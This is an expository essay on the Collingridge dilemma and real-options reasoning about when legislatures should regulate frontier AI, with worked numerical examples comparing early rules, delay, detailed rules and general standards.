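# The Collingridge dilemma and real-options reasoning about when to regulate frontier AI

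## Collingridge's dilemma and why frontier AI raises it

The Collingridge dilemma concerns when to regulate a new technology. While few people use the technology, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what ought to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms, users and infrastructure have grown around it, and change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He drew on nuclear power, air and water pollution and the history of the motor car. The dilemma is now a standard reference in the study of technology policy, and legal scholars and commentators apply it to artificial intelligence.

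Legislators face the Collingridge dilemma when they decide how soon to regulate AI. Suppose a bill would require companies to run safety tests on each new top-tier model and satisfy a regulator with the results before releasing it. Parliament can pass the bill now or in three years. If it acts now, it must specify which tests count, what counts as failure and which models are covered, while the science of testing is young and the worst uses of the models may not have appeared. In three years legislators will probably know more about all of that. But by then hospitals, banks and software firms may rely on models that nobody tested in this way, and developers will have planned their products and data centres on the assumption that they can release a model when they think it is ready.

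*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them, so the term covers different models and firms as better models appear. A *binding rule* is a legal duty that limits or sets conditions on what developers may build or release. The testing bill would be a binding rule, but a law that only required companies to publish their test results would not, because a company could publish bad results and still release the model.

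A *sunk cost* is a cost that nobody can recover if a later decision goes the other way. If the bill is repealed, a developer can move the staff it hired for compliance to other work, but a laboratory it fitted out for one prescribed test may be worth almost nothing. A step is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or can undo it only at high cost. A rule can become irreversible once agencies and established companies have adapted to it, and a harm can be irreversible too. The spread of a technology can also be irreversible. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, strangers can copy them, and a later law cannot retrieve the copies.

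A legislature can regulate too early or too late. A *premature rule* is a binding rule that a legislature adopts before it knows the facts that would have changed the rule's content. A *delayed rule* is one it adopts after avoidable harm or entrenchment has occurred. One statute can be premature on one issue and delayed on another, because strong evidence about AI-assisted computer intrusion, for example, may arrive years before strong evidence about effects on schooling.

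### The argument of 1980

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold together. At the start, people can change the technology but know too little to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early lack of knowledge is the *information problem*. The later loss of the ability to change course is the *entrenchment problem*, which many writers call the power problem.

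Collingridge never laid out the dilemma as a formal argument, but Croy (1996) does in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In Croy's version, anyone trying to control a technology either predicts its consequences early or reacts to them as they unfold. Prediction fails because forecasts are unreliable, and reaction fails because the technology has become rigid by then, so control fails. An opponent can dispute that prediction fails, that reaction fails, or that there is nothing in between. Collingridge thought that most people had tried to make prediction work, and that this was hopeless. He proposed instead to keep technologies from becoming rigid.

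Collingridge illustrates the dilemma with the car. In 1908 a manufacturer or legislator could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, these effects were well known, but hardly anything about the car was easy to change.

Collingridge argued that early decisions about a technology are made under ignorance, meaning that the people deciding cannot list all the possible outcomes. Decision theorists distinguish this from risk, where a person can list the outcomes and attach a probability to each. Bayesian decision theory, the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities, therefore cannot be applied to these early decisions. Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by the discovery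 of errors. He concluded that people who demand a full justification before any decision will end up hiding their uncertainty in order to supply one.

The list is hard to complete because a technology's effects depend on what happens after its invention, as the environmental law professor Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A young technology can still take many shapes, and its effects appear only as companies build it into products and sell them widely, and as people change their behaviour in response. An engineer who knew everything about the smartphone's circuits could not have predicted from them how it would affect driving safety. Parson adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to particular people, whereas the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and to fall on everyone. So the evidence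 for going ahead arrives earlier, and the people who stand to benefit can present it.

One item on the car's list, lead in petrol, suggests that Collingridge overstated the point, though. Perhaps nobody could foresee it in 1908, but several people saw the danger when the choice arose in the 1920s. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* reports that when General Motors first proposed the additive, alarmed scientists urged the government to investigate. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen very gradually.

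Henderson lacked a measurement. Half a century later, Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from thousands of children and compared the lead in them with school records. Sutton reports in a history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World* that children in districts with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and that the more exposed children scored four IQ points lower on average. People had correctly suspected the harm from the beginning, so the information problem in this case was a shortage of proof that could win an argument against a profitable product.

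### How entrenchment works

A technology becomes entrenched as other things come to depend on it, starting with complementary technologies. Cars need refineries, filling stations, roads and repair shops, and each of these takes a form that suits the car as it is. Engine makers design for the fuel on sale and refiners blend fuel for the engines on the road, so a legislator who wants to change the fuel has to consider both. Lead was added to petrol from the 1920s, and by the 1970s removing it required planning for both industries. Collingridge knew this case well because he supervised the thesis of McEvoy (1979), who modelled the options for removing lead to show policymakers which were cost-effective.

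As a technology spreads, people invest money in it, much of which they can't recover. Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large units often do produce more cheaply, which is why people build them. The disadvantage appears only if the decision to build them turns out to be a mistake, because the response is then slow and the write-off is large.

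Investment can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. Collingridge called one version of this the hedging circle. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built large power stations to avoid a shortage. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast looked correct. Because the planners considered only the harm a shortage would cause, building too much always seemed the cautious course.

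Meanwhile, users come to depend on the technology. With cars, people learn to drive, families move to places that only a car can reach, and employers stop providing for people who arrive any other way. Even if these people have no opinion about regulation, they have rearranged their lives around the technology, so changing it now burdens them in a way it would not have earlier.

The last source of entrenchment is political: organised interests resist regulation. When Needleman's findings appeared, the Lead Industries Association appealed to Congress to abandon or delay legislation on leaded petrol. Such groups form only after a technology begins to earn revenue that they want to protect. Collingridge thought competition reduces the options further, because rival firms or nations that share one vision of the future compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives.

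Entrenchment also distorts the available information. Collingridge observed that large organisations and governments commission much of the available expertise, which tends to serve their needs, and that a few authorities can dominate a field. Genus and Stirling recount what he called the Kehoe problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings entrenched a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Parson cites similar work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure pushes governments to settle scientific uncertainty in favour of heavier exploitation. The usual summary of the dilemma, in which knowledge rises steadily while control falls, therefore overstates the benefit of waiting, because more people acquire a stake in how the data are interpreted as the data accumulate.

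### The remedy

Most accounts of the dilemma leave out what Collingridge recommended, which makes him seem a pessimist. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature cites him far more than it engages with him. He argued that because forecasting fails, people should prefer decisions that are corrigible. This is a demanding standard. People must be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake must do little damage while it lasts, and they must be able to undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

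Collingridge also advised choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open, which he thought came to the same thing. (Economists call the value of keeping a decision open its option value.) In practice this meant favouring many small units over a few giant ones and developing several technologies at once. Where nobody could predict the cost of a correction, it meant choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less money. It also meant continuing to monitor a technology after it had become entrenched. He even said that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

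Collingridge had machines and power stations in mind, but his standard of corrigibility also applies to laws. A corrigible version of the testing bill would let an agency replace a test that had stopped measuring anything useful, would make failures visible within months, and would not require companies to spend large sums on equipment for one method. Parson similarly concludes that when governments adopt rules under deep uncertainty, officials must be able to tighten them, loosen them or change their scope. He acknowledges that this shifts authority from elected bodies to technical ones.

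Croy raises the most awkward objection to Collingridge's remedy. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge acknowledged, and deciding how much to spend on it requires knowing how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee polluted air, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring it either. Collingridge had a partial answer. He said one can judge a system's flexibility by how fast it responds and how much performance it loses when something goes wrong, without predicting how its surroundings will affect it. Croy replies that this measures flexibility but doesn't show that it is worth the money.

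Croy's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Insuring against errors is hard to justify without at least a rough idea of how bad they could be. But total ignorance is also rare. In his example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that developers should always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue. Genus and Stirling add a difficulty that Collingridge did not resolve. Some problems, such as climate change, seem to require fast and large changes, which are hard to reconcile with Collingridge's preference for small steps.

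### The pacing problem

People often conflate the dilemma with the *pacing problem*, the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. In a popular version from *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The policy writer Adam Thierer has called the Collingridge dilemma a restatement of the same idea.

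The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than technology. A parliament that could pass a sound statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. Nuclear power stations take years to plan and build, which gives a legislature ample time to keep up, yet Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. Faster procedures and standing agencies help with pacing, but they do not help legislators foresee a technology's consequences.

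Frontier AI raises both the pacing problem and the information problem, and arguments about it shift from one to the other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow frontier development. A commentary on it in Notizie.it, an Italian news site, first discusses pacing, treating the law's lag as partly unavoidable because legal procedures are slow for democratic reasons. It then turns to the information problem, saying that some risks become knowable only during development. This problem would remain even if parliaments worked as fast as software companies.

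### Objections to the dilemma

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power.

They point out that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that he pictures innovation as a chain running from the laboratory to the market. In a companion paper, *Towards a prospective technology assessment* (2010), they argue that research continues throughout the process, so early intervention remains possible at many points along many paths. Frontier AI supports this view, because a model's release comes late in its development but early in its use by hospitals, for example.

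The objection refutes the division of a technology's development into two separate stages, but the dilemma can survive without that division. It requires only that knowledge about a technology and the difficulty of changing it tend to rise together. How fast each rises then matters, and this varies. Parson, reviewing some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the tension real and widespread but much less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Industrial democracies, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road, and regulation later cut their emissions. He counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can recover from the delay, without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

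Other critics argue that people's choices shape technologies throughout their development, not only after they reach society. Liebert and Schmidt think Collingridge looked at technology from the outside and so overlooked the purposes for which researchers and companies develop it, which insiders can know early. Genus and Stirling report similar criticisms from other scholars, along with Collingridge's rather defensive 1985 reply that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

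The history of leaded petrol supports the critics here. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that researchers at General Motors knew of other additives that would stop engine knock but believed they could make more money with lead. Anyone who asked about purposes and alternatives in the 1920s could have learned something useful without a forecast. But knowing that the company wanted a smoother engine and a profit would not have let anyone predict how many IQ points a child would lose.

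The remaining complaint is about the word "control", which suggests that someone is in charge. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge has outside actors such as politicians in mind, and that he sometimes slips into the passive voice, which leaves out who does the controlling. Genus and Stirling find the metaphor dated and prefer to talk about accountability. But they also defend Collingridge by pointing to his 1992 book, which described learning by trial and error as something that separate interest groups do together, sharing power and each holding a veto. So he did not believe in a single controller, at least by then. However, he never explained how to decide which groups count as affected or how weak ones would get a hearing, and a group with a veto could block the correction of a bad project as well as the project itself.

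No single authority controls AI, and this matters in practice. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states reproduces the dilemma in policymaking. Governments judge risks according to their strategic interests and write AI law partly to gain an advantage over one another. The resulting fragmentation makes it harder for them to learn from each other's rules. A parliament weighing the testing bill controls only its own market and has to guess what other governments will do.

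### What is particular to frontier AI

The information problem is severe for frontier AI because the models are general-purpose. Parson finds that effects are hardest to foresee when an innovation can be used in many ways, because they then depend on what people choose to do with it. He also lists artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies, whose names each cover a mixed set of activities. A rule that relies on such a name to set its scope can cover harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, and stop working when developers make small changes. Shen also points to rapid iteration and opacity. Evidence about one model may not apply to its successor, and even the developer cannot determine everything a trained system will do by inspecting it.

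Some features of frontier AI make the dilemma less severe. A new technology can do harm through an old mechanism, and Parson counts most of the regulatory successes of recent decades as cases of that kind. Fraud and computer intrusion, for example, are already covered by laws and investigators, whether or not a model helped to commit them. Developers can also test a finished model before anyone outside the company uses it, and they tend to announce what they are trying to build. Nothing comparable existed for the social consequences of the car. These tests are better at measuring what a model can do than at predicting what millions of users will do with it, so they reduce the information problem without removing it.

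Collingridge's signs of rigidity fit the frontier AI industry well. Frontier models need heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, and competition among firms and states pushes them all along one path. Because the models can be used in many sectors, dependence can build up in all of them at once. Developers also cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them.

However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it for every customer at once, which no car maker could do, though customers who have built their business on the model will object. There are also few firms at the frontier. Parson attributes the safety records of civil aviation and nuclear power partly to competent organisations running a limited number of facilities or using highly standardised designs, and partly to broad agreement that the risks needed strict control. Frontier AI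 is concentrated in a roughly similar way, but there is not yet broad agreement that its risks need strict control.

Concentration also has a political drawback. Although a handful of firms is easier to inspect than a thousand, it is also better placed to write its own rules. The commentary in Notizie.it raises this objection to the September 2026 proposal, noting that the companies asking governments to help them slow down had also outlined who would do the evaluating, by which standards and within what body. It adds that strict standards might favour the firms that already dominate.

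## The value of waiting before making a rule

Companies face a similar timing problem when they consider an investment they cannot undo. Business schools usually teach the net present value rule, under which a company converts a project's expected income into today's money, subtracts the cost, and invests if the result is positive. In the 1980s economists showed that this rule can give the wrong answer when the cost cannot be recovered, the income is uncertain and the company could invest later instead. Such a company holds a *real option*, the ability to take a costly step later, after learning more, without any obligation to take it. Legal scholars have since applied real-options theory to legislation, and it now appears in arguments for delaying AI laws.

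### A factory and a canal

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the error with an imaginary widget factory. The factory costs $800 to build and produces one widget a year for ever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected gain of $300 and passes the usual net-present-value test.

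But the company can also wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. Half the time it builds nothing and gains nothing. The other half it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, a gain of $850. The average gain is $425 in a year's time, or $386 in today's money. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though the company gives up a year of sales. Pindyck treats the $386 as part of the cost of building now, because a company that builds gives up the chance to wait. That brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth today.

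Whether the company should wait depends on the factory's cost and the probability of a price rise. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. At the original cost of $800, it should build at once only if the probability of a price rise is above 0.88. The usual test would be correct if the company had to choose between building now and never building.

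In a more general version of the problem, the project's value never stops changing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with the example of a government deciding whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would irreversibly damage the park's ecology, but the government can reverse a decision to postpone construction at any time. So the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

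McDonald and Siegel derive that margin. Suppose the value of the benefits grows at an average rate α with a yearly variance of σ², and the discount rate is ρ. The government should wait until the benefits reach b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b is the positive solution of ½σ²b² + (α − ½σ²)b = ρ. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, no trend and a variance of 0.02 (typical moves of about 14 per cent a year), b equals 2, so the benefits must be twice the cost. A project whose benefits equal its cost today has no net value on the usual test, but the option to build it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

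Delay can also destroy value. If the benefits shrink by 5 per cent a year while the government waits, the required ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2 and the option is worth only about 6 cents per dollar. Waiting has no value if the government could always get its money back. McDonald and Siegel repeated in their 1986 article that a ratio of 2 is optimal under reasonable assumptions. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* became a common reference for later work.

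### Laws as investments

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001; published in a law and economics journal in 2004) compares adopting a law to buying a productive asset. A legislature pays a cost now, expects benefits over many years, and cannot recover the cost if the law proves ineffective or undesirable. The benefits are uncertain because circumstances may change and make the law obsolete. The legislature can usually postpone the decision, but it then forgoes the good the law would have done in the meantime.

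Fagan and Khan write in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* that lawmakers in this model delay to the extent that the expense of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing over time, and its immediate benefits are small. The testing bill might meet all four conditions. A prescribed laboratory is a sunk cost, the science of testing is improving, more people will use the models each year, and today's models may do little of the damage that the tests look for. The case for delay weakens if any of these is false. For example, testing might not improve much in three years, or the models might already be causing serious harm.

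The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* on real options point out that waiting is worth more when useful information will arrive soon, and that a decision-maker must have good reason to expect any to arrive.

Parisi and colleagues focus on the cost of lawmaking. Hearings and drafting for the testing bill would probably cost much less than what developers would spend on compliance and what their customers would lose if useful models arrived late. An economic argument for delaying AI laws therefore depends mainly on these larger costs and how much of them is sunk.

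The widget factory also differs from a law because one company pays for the factory, bears the cost of delay and collects the income. When a parliament delays a safety rule, developers save money while other people may suffer the harm. Fagan and Khan cite Posner and Gersen, who made the related point in 2007 that the timing of a law affects how its burdens and benefits fall on competing groups. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can show that delay is efficient without showing that it is fair to the people harmed.

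### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the testing bill addresses a risk that is serious with probability 0.4 and otherwise harmless. If the risk is serious, it causes harm of 50 in period 1 and 250 in period 2. The rule has a sunk cost of 100 and prevents all the harm from the moment it takes effect. Parliament does not discount the future, and by the end of period 1 everyone knows whether the risk is serious.

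If parliament acts now, it pays 100 in every case and has a 0.4 chance of preventing harm of 300, so acting now is worth 0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20. If parliament waits, it cannot prevent the harm in period 1 and can prevent only the remaining 250, but it pays for the rule only if the risk proves serious. Waiting is worth 0.4 × (250 − 100) = 60. The table gives the value of each choice compared with never making the rule.

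| Choice | Risk is serious (probability 0.4) | Risk is harmless (probability 0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 300 − 100 = 200 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait for one period | 250 − 100 = 150 | 0 | 60 |
| Never make the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting now passes the usual test because its expected value of 20 is above zero, but waiting is better by 40. Waiting spares parliament a 0.6 chance of wasting 100, an expected saving of 60, but brings a 0.4 chance of harm of 50, an expected loss of 20.

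The same comparison works for any numbers. Call the probability p, the sunk cost C, and the harm in the two periods h₁ and h₂. Acting now is worth p(h₁ + h₂) − C, and waiting is worth p(h₂ − C). Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (1 − p)C − ph₁. So parliament should wait if

(1 − p) × C > p × h₁.

In words, it should wait if the expected cost of an unnecessary rule is greater than the expected harm during the delay.

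Parliament needs stronger evidence to act now if it has the option to wait. If it had to choose between now and never, it should act whenever p is above C/(h₁ + h₂), which is 100/300, or 1/3. If it can wait, it should act now only when p is above C/(C + h₁), which is 100/150, or 2/3. Between those two probabilities, the bill's expected benefits exceed its costs, but parliament would still do better to wait.

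The test does not include the harm in period 2. If that harm were 2,500 instead of 250, acting now would be worth 920 and waiting 960, still a difference of 40. A rule made in period 2 prevents this later harm just as well as a rule made today, so the size of the harm is no reason to act sooner. Advocates of early AI legislation often stress how bad the eventual harm could be. On these assumptions, they should instead show that much of it would occur during the delay, or that a later rule would come too late to prevent it.

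This result holds only if the later harm is larger than the cost of the rule, since otherwise parliament would never make the rule in period 2. The rule must also be as cheap and effective later as it is now, which would not be the case if harm in period 1 were irreversible or the industry were entrenched by period 2.

### What an early rule can add

Parisi and colleagues extend their model to laws that produce information once they are in force. By adopting the testing bill, a parliament would learn much more than it could by watching from outside about which tests developers can carry out, how often models fail them and which parts of the text are unclear. If that information is worth L, parliament should wait only if (1 − p)C is greater than ph₁ + L. In the example, L would have to exceed 40 to justify acting now. That is a lot for a rule that costs 100, and parliament might get some of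 the same information from a cheaper measure, such as a trial with volunteers.

Their other extension concerns politicians' time preference, which can encourage either delay or early action. Suppose a government counts everything in period 2 at half its value, because it may be out of office by then. In the example, acting now would be worth 0.4 × (50 + 125) − 100 = −30, and waiting would be worth 0.4 × 75 = 30. Because the cost of the rule comes first and most of the benefit later, a short-sighted government delays even more readily. But a government that gets credit for passing a law this year, and leaves its successors to deal with the cost, will be tempted to act too early.

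An early rule can also encourage private precautions. In Fagan and Khan's model, lawmakers announce when a rule will take effect, and citizens then decide how much to spend on precautions that make it work better. For example, people will invest in homes behind a planned sea wall only if they expect the wall to be built before the flood. The later the date, the less they invest, so the best date for the rule is earlier than it would be if their precautions did not depend on its timing. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects a testing requirement next year has a reason to train testers now.

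Fagan and Khan assume, however, that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing. This is plausible for floods but less so for AI, because developers would be burdened by the rule and might respond to an early announcement by lobbying against the rule or releasing models before it takes effect. Their model therefore gives stronger support to early rules that developers also want.

In *The Virtues of Hesitation*, Khan and Stinchcombe give a reason for caution about the common advice to wait until a technology "settles down". They study decisions in which circumstances change at random moments, every response costs money, and the next change may make the response inappropriate. Lawmakers can learn from the passing of time if the chance of another change rises or falls as they wait. If new kinds of model are equally likely to appear in any month, lawmakers learn nothing from a quiet year about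 whether the next will be quiet. They may still learn other things that year, such as how dangerous the existing models are.

### Detailed rules and general standards

A legislature also chooses how much detail to put in a law. The testing bill could list particular tests, pass marks and a technical threshold that determines which models it covers. Or it could require developers to take reasonable care before releasing a powerful model, and leave regulators and courts to decide what that means. Lawyers call the detailed version a rule and the general version a standard.

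In *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) treat a law's level of detail as a matter of flexibility. A precise law becomes obsolete sooner in a fast-changing field, so lawmakers can either wait for more information or write a less precise one. They find that waiting is worth more when the law is more precise. In the published version, Deffains and Obidzinski (2009) likewise conclude that the delay should be shorter when the law is less precise.

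In the worked example, where the probability is 0.4, parliament should wait if 0.6 × C is greater than 20, where C is the rule's sunk cost. For equally effective rules, that means waiting whenever the sunk cost is above about 33. The detailed bill has a sunk cost of 100, because developers buy equipment for tests that may prove pointless. If a general duty of care put only 30 at risk, parliament should adopt it now. Someone who thinks it is too early for detailed AI rules can therefore consistently support a general duty today.

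A standard also has drawbacks, though. It may prevent less harm than a detailed rule, because developers can argue about what reasonable care requires. They must also spend money finding out, perhaps through years of litigation. Some of the work parliament saves by drafting vaguely therefore falls to the courts. How much depends on whether regulators issue guidance and revise it quickly.

### The case for waiting on AI bills

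*The Value of Waiting*, published in February 2025 by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is the clearest application of these ideas to AI. It argues that the pacing problem is often a reason to wait. Regulators can act now or keep their authority for later, and the value of a new regulation should include its effect on that later choice. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observed that people considering a new technology choose between adopting it now and deferring the decision, not between adopting it and rejecting it for good. Similarly, a legislature that declines to pass an AI bill this year has deferred the decision about whether to regulate AI.

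His best argument is that many laws already apply to AI. He counts more than 500 relevant US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. He also cites cases on algorithmic discrimination, consumer protection powers, the power to recall products, and an open investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. He thinks a new statute is only one way to govern a technology, and often the least efficient in a fast-moving industry.

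This argument considerably strengthens the case for waiting. The worked example assumes there is no protection during period 1 unless parliament passes the bill. Suppose existing law already prevents half of that period's harm, so that waiting leads to a loss of 25 instead of 50 if the risk is serious. The probability needed to justify acting now rises from 2/3 to 100/125, or 0.8. If existing law also prevents half of the harm in period 2, acting now is worth 0.4 × 150 − 100 = −40 and fails even the usual test.

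Rinehart could also have argued that rapid progress favours delay, though critics usually cite the pace of AI as a reason for haste. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how companies adopt AI, finds that faster progress can make waiting more attractive. A company that installs a system today may capture only part of later improvements, but if it waits, it can buy the better system. Similarly, a law written around today's tests may lose much of its value when the models change. However, Tewari's result depends on how adaptable the early investment is, and an adaptable law would lose less. Faster progress could also increase the harm during the delay.

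Rinehart's point about existing law is strong for fraud, unfair lending and defective products, but weaker for risks that no existing agency has a duty to examine. Discrimination suits and product recalls usually follow an injury, so they are useful where courts can identify the injury and compensate for it. They do not require a developer to look for a dangerous capability before releasing a model, which is the purpose of the testing bill. The count of 500 documents also does not measure how much harm they prevent, and it includes standards as well as regulations.

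His brief answer to people who worry about more extreme risks is that speculative risks are a matter for federal law, not hurried state bills, and that detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them. The preference for federal law is reasonable, but it is about which legislature should act, not when. Detection helps only if someone can still prevent the harm afterward, and governments need a source of information to detect anything.

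### Whether a legislature really holds an option

The management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that a series of decisions is not a real option just because each decision follows from the last. Tewari condenses their argument into three requirements: a credible right, a bounded loss and a meaningful decision later. A share option meets all three. The contract guarantees the right to buy, the buyer can lose no more than the price of the option, and on a fixed date the buyer must use the option or let it expire.

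A legislature's right to act later is less secure. It keeps the legal power to pass a law, but it may not find the votes. An agency can hold its authority in reserve, as Rinehart describes, only if a statute has already granted that authority. Suppose parliament will pass the rule in period 2 with probability r if the risk proves serious. Waiting is then worth 60 × r, which is better than acting now only if r is above 1/3. Most parliaments could probably meet that standard for a proven danger. But if the harm in period 2 is 2,500, waiting is worth 960 × r against 920 for acting now, so r must be above about 0.96. The size of the later harm gave no reason to hurry when parliament was certain to respond, but if there is even a small chance that it will fail to respond, a very large harm becomes a strong reason to act early.

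Companies can also affect whether regulators keep the option to act later. A study of when regulators should step in, described by Bocconi University, found that businesses may deliberately make their actions harder to reverse, for example by integrating two platforms soon after a merger. The case for acting beforehand is stronger where companies can do this.

A legislature considering frontier AI also has no contract that limits its losses while it waits. The example assumes that the harm in period 1 is 50, but if it were more than 150, parliament should act now even at a probability of 0.4. The legislature therefore has to estimate how bad the harm could become before it can respond.

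The later decision may also never come. Adner and Levinthal are mainly concerned with companies that start a project on the understanding that they can abandon it, and then fail to do so. Nobody can prove that a project will never succeed, because there is always another market to try or another year of research to fund. The people running it have careers at stake, and they usually face no deadline for deciding. Managers at one technology firm told them of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

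A legislature faces the opposite danger, that it will keep waiting. Opponents of a rule can always say that the harm is not yet proven and that another year of study would help. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for half a century while its critics lacked a decisive measurement. Adner and Levinthal recommend that companies set milestones, criteria and strict deadlines at the start, though they accept that rigid criteria may lead a company to discard useful discoveries. A legislature that postpones a bill could similarly say when it will decide and what evidence would change its mind. Rinehart would wait until "we actually understand what needs to be regulated", a condition that includes no date or test.

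Adner and Levinthal also note that the method works much better when people know the probabilities, which Collingridge thought impossible early in a technology's life. If he is right, nobody can supply the 0.4 in the worked example. The example is still of some use, because a legislature only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 2/3, and it may not need an exact figure to do that. But it must still know what the risk is and roughly how much harm a delay would allow, so the calculation doesn't help with effects that nobody has thought of.

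### What waiting costs firms

A legislature that waits to make a rule leaves companies unsure what the law will be. Rinehart acknowledges this, writing that the regulatory real option "shows up on their ledgers as regulatory uncertainty". Companies often want clear rules because these reduce the risk of litigation. He says Meta supports a federal law on children's apps for this reason, since complying with one federal law is easier than complying with many state laws or fighting court cases. But he thinks a poorly designed state law, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

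Real-options theory also explains why uncertainty discourages investment. A company deciding whether to build a data centre or a new product has the option to wait, and an unpredictable law makes that option more valuable. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. *Wait and See* (Stokey, 2016) describes an earlier model in which investors cannot tell at first that conditions have changed, so nobody invests for at least one period.

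In the worked example, waiting beats acting now by 40. Parliament should act now if uncertainty about the law costs companies and their customers more than that, as it may well do when a bill has been pending for years and affects large investments. But an early law removes the uncertainty only if companies expect it to last. If parliament clearly wrote the testing bill before it understood the tests, developers will expect amendments and remain cautious.

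The value of waiting depends partly on whether investors trust lawmakers to keep to a policy. In *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, Anderlini and colleagues compare rigid law, which is fixed in advance, with flexible law, which lawmakers set after seeing the current technology. They find that rigid law is better at early stages of a technology's development, because lawmakers then have the most difficulty committing to a policy. Flexible law is better at intermediate stages, when the law needs to change. The early-stage finding goes against the usual advice to wait while a technology is young, although they also find that rigid law can lead companies to invest too much in research.

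## When waiting is itself the irreversible choice

While a legislature postpones a rule, developers may publish a model's weights or sell their models to thousands of hospitals, and a later law may be unable to undo either. In such cases, option value favours restraining developers early. Postponing a factory is different because the site stays empty and the company can still build there later. Economists used option value to defend restraint some years before they applied it to factories.

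### Preserving land

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a tract of wild land. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development cannot be undone. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both found that people who expect to learn more should be slower to take the irreversible step. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

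For example, suppose developing a valley brings 10 in each of two periods. Leaving it wild brings 8 in period 1 and, with equal probability, either 18 or nothing in period 2. The wild valley is worth 9 on average in period 2, so development looks better in both periods. Developing now brings 20 in total, and never developing brings 17 on average.

But a government that leaves the valley wild in period 1 will know the wild valley's value by period 2. If the value is 18, it keeps the valley wild. If the value is 0, it develops the valley and gains 10. These outcomes average 14, and adding the 8 from period 1 gives a total of 22. A government that used only the averages would therefore develop the valley too soon.

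Arrow and Fisher call the value of this learning quasi-option value. Traeger (2014) explains how it differs from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the valley is preserved, which here is 14 − 10 = 4. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from preserving the valley, which is 2 because the government gives up 2 in period 1.

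People seem to follow this reasoning in practice. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, varied how much information subjects expected to receive before a later choice, and the results strongly supported Henry's prediction.

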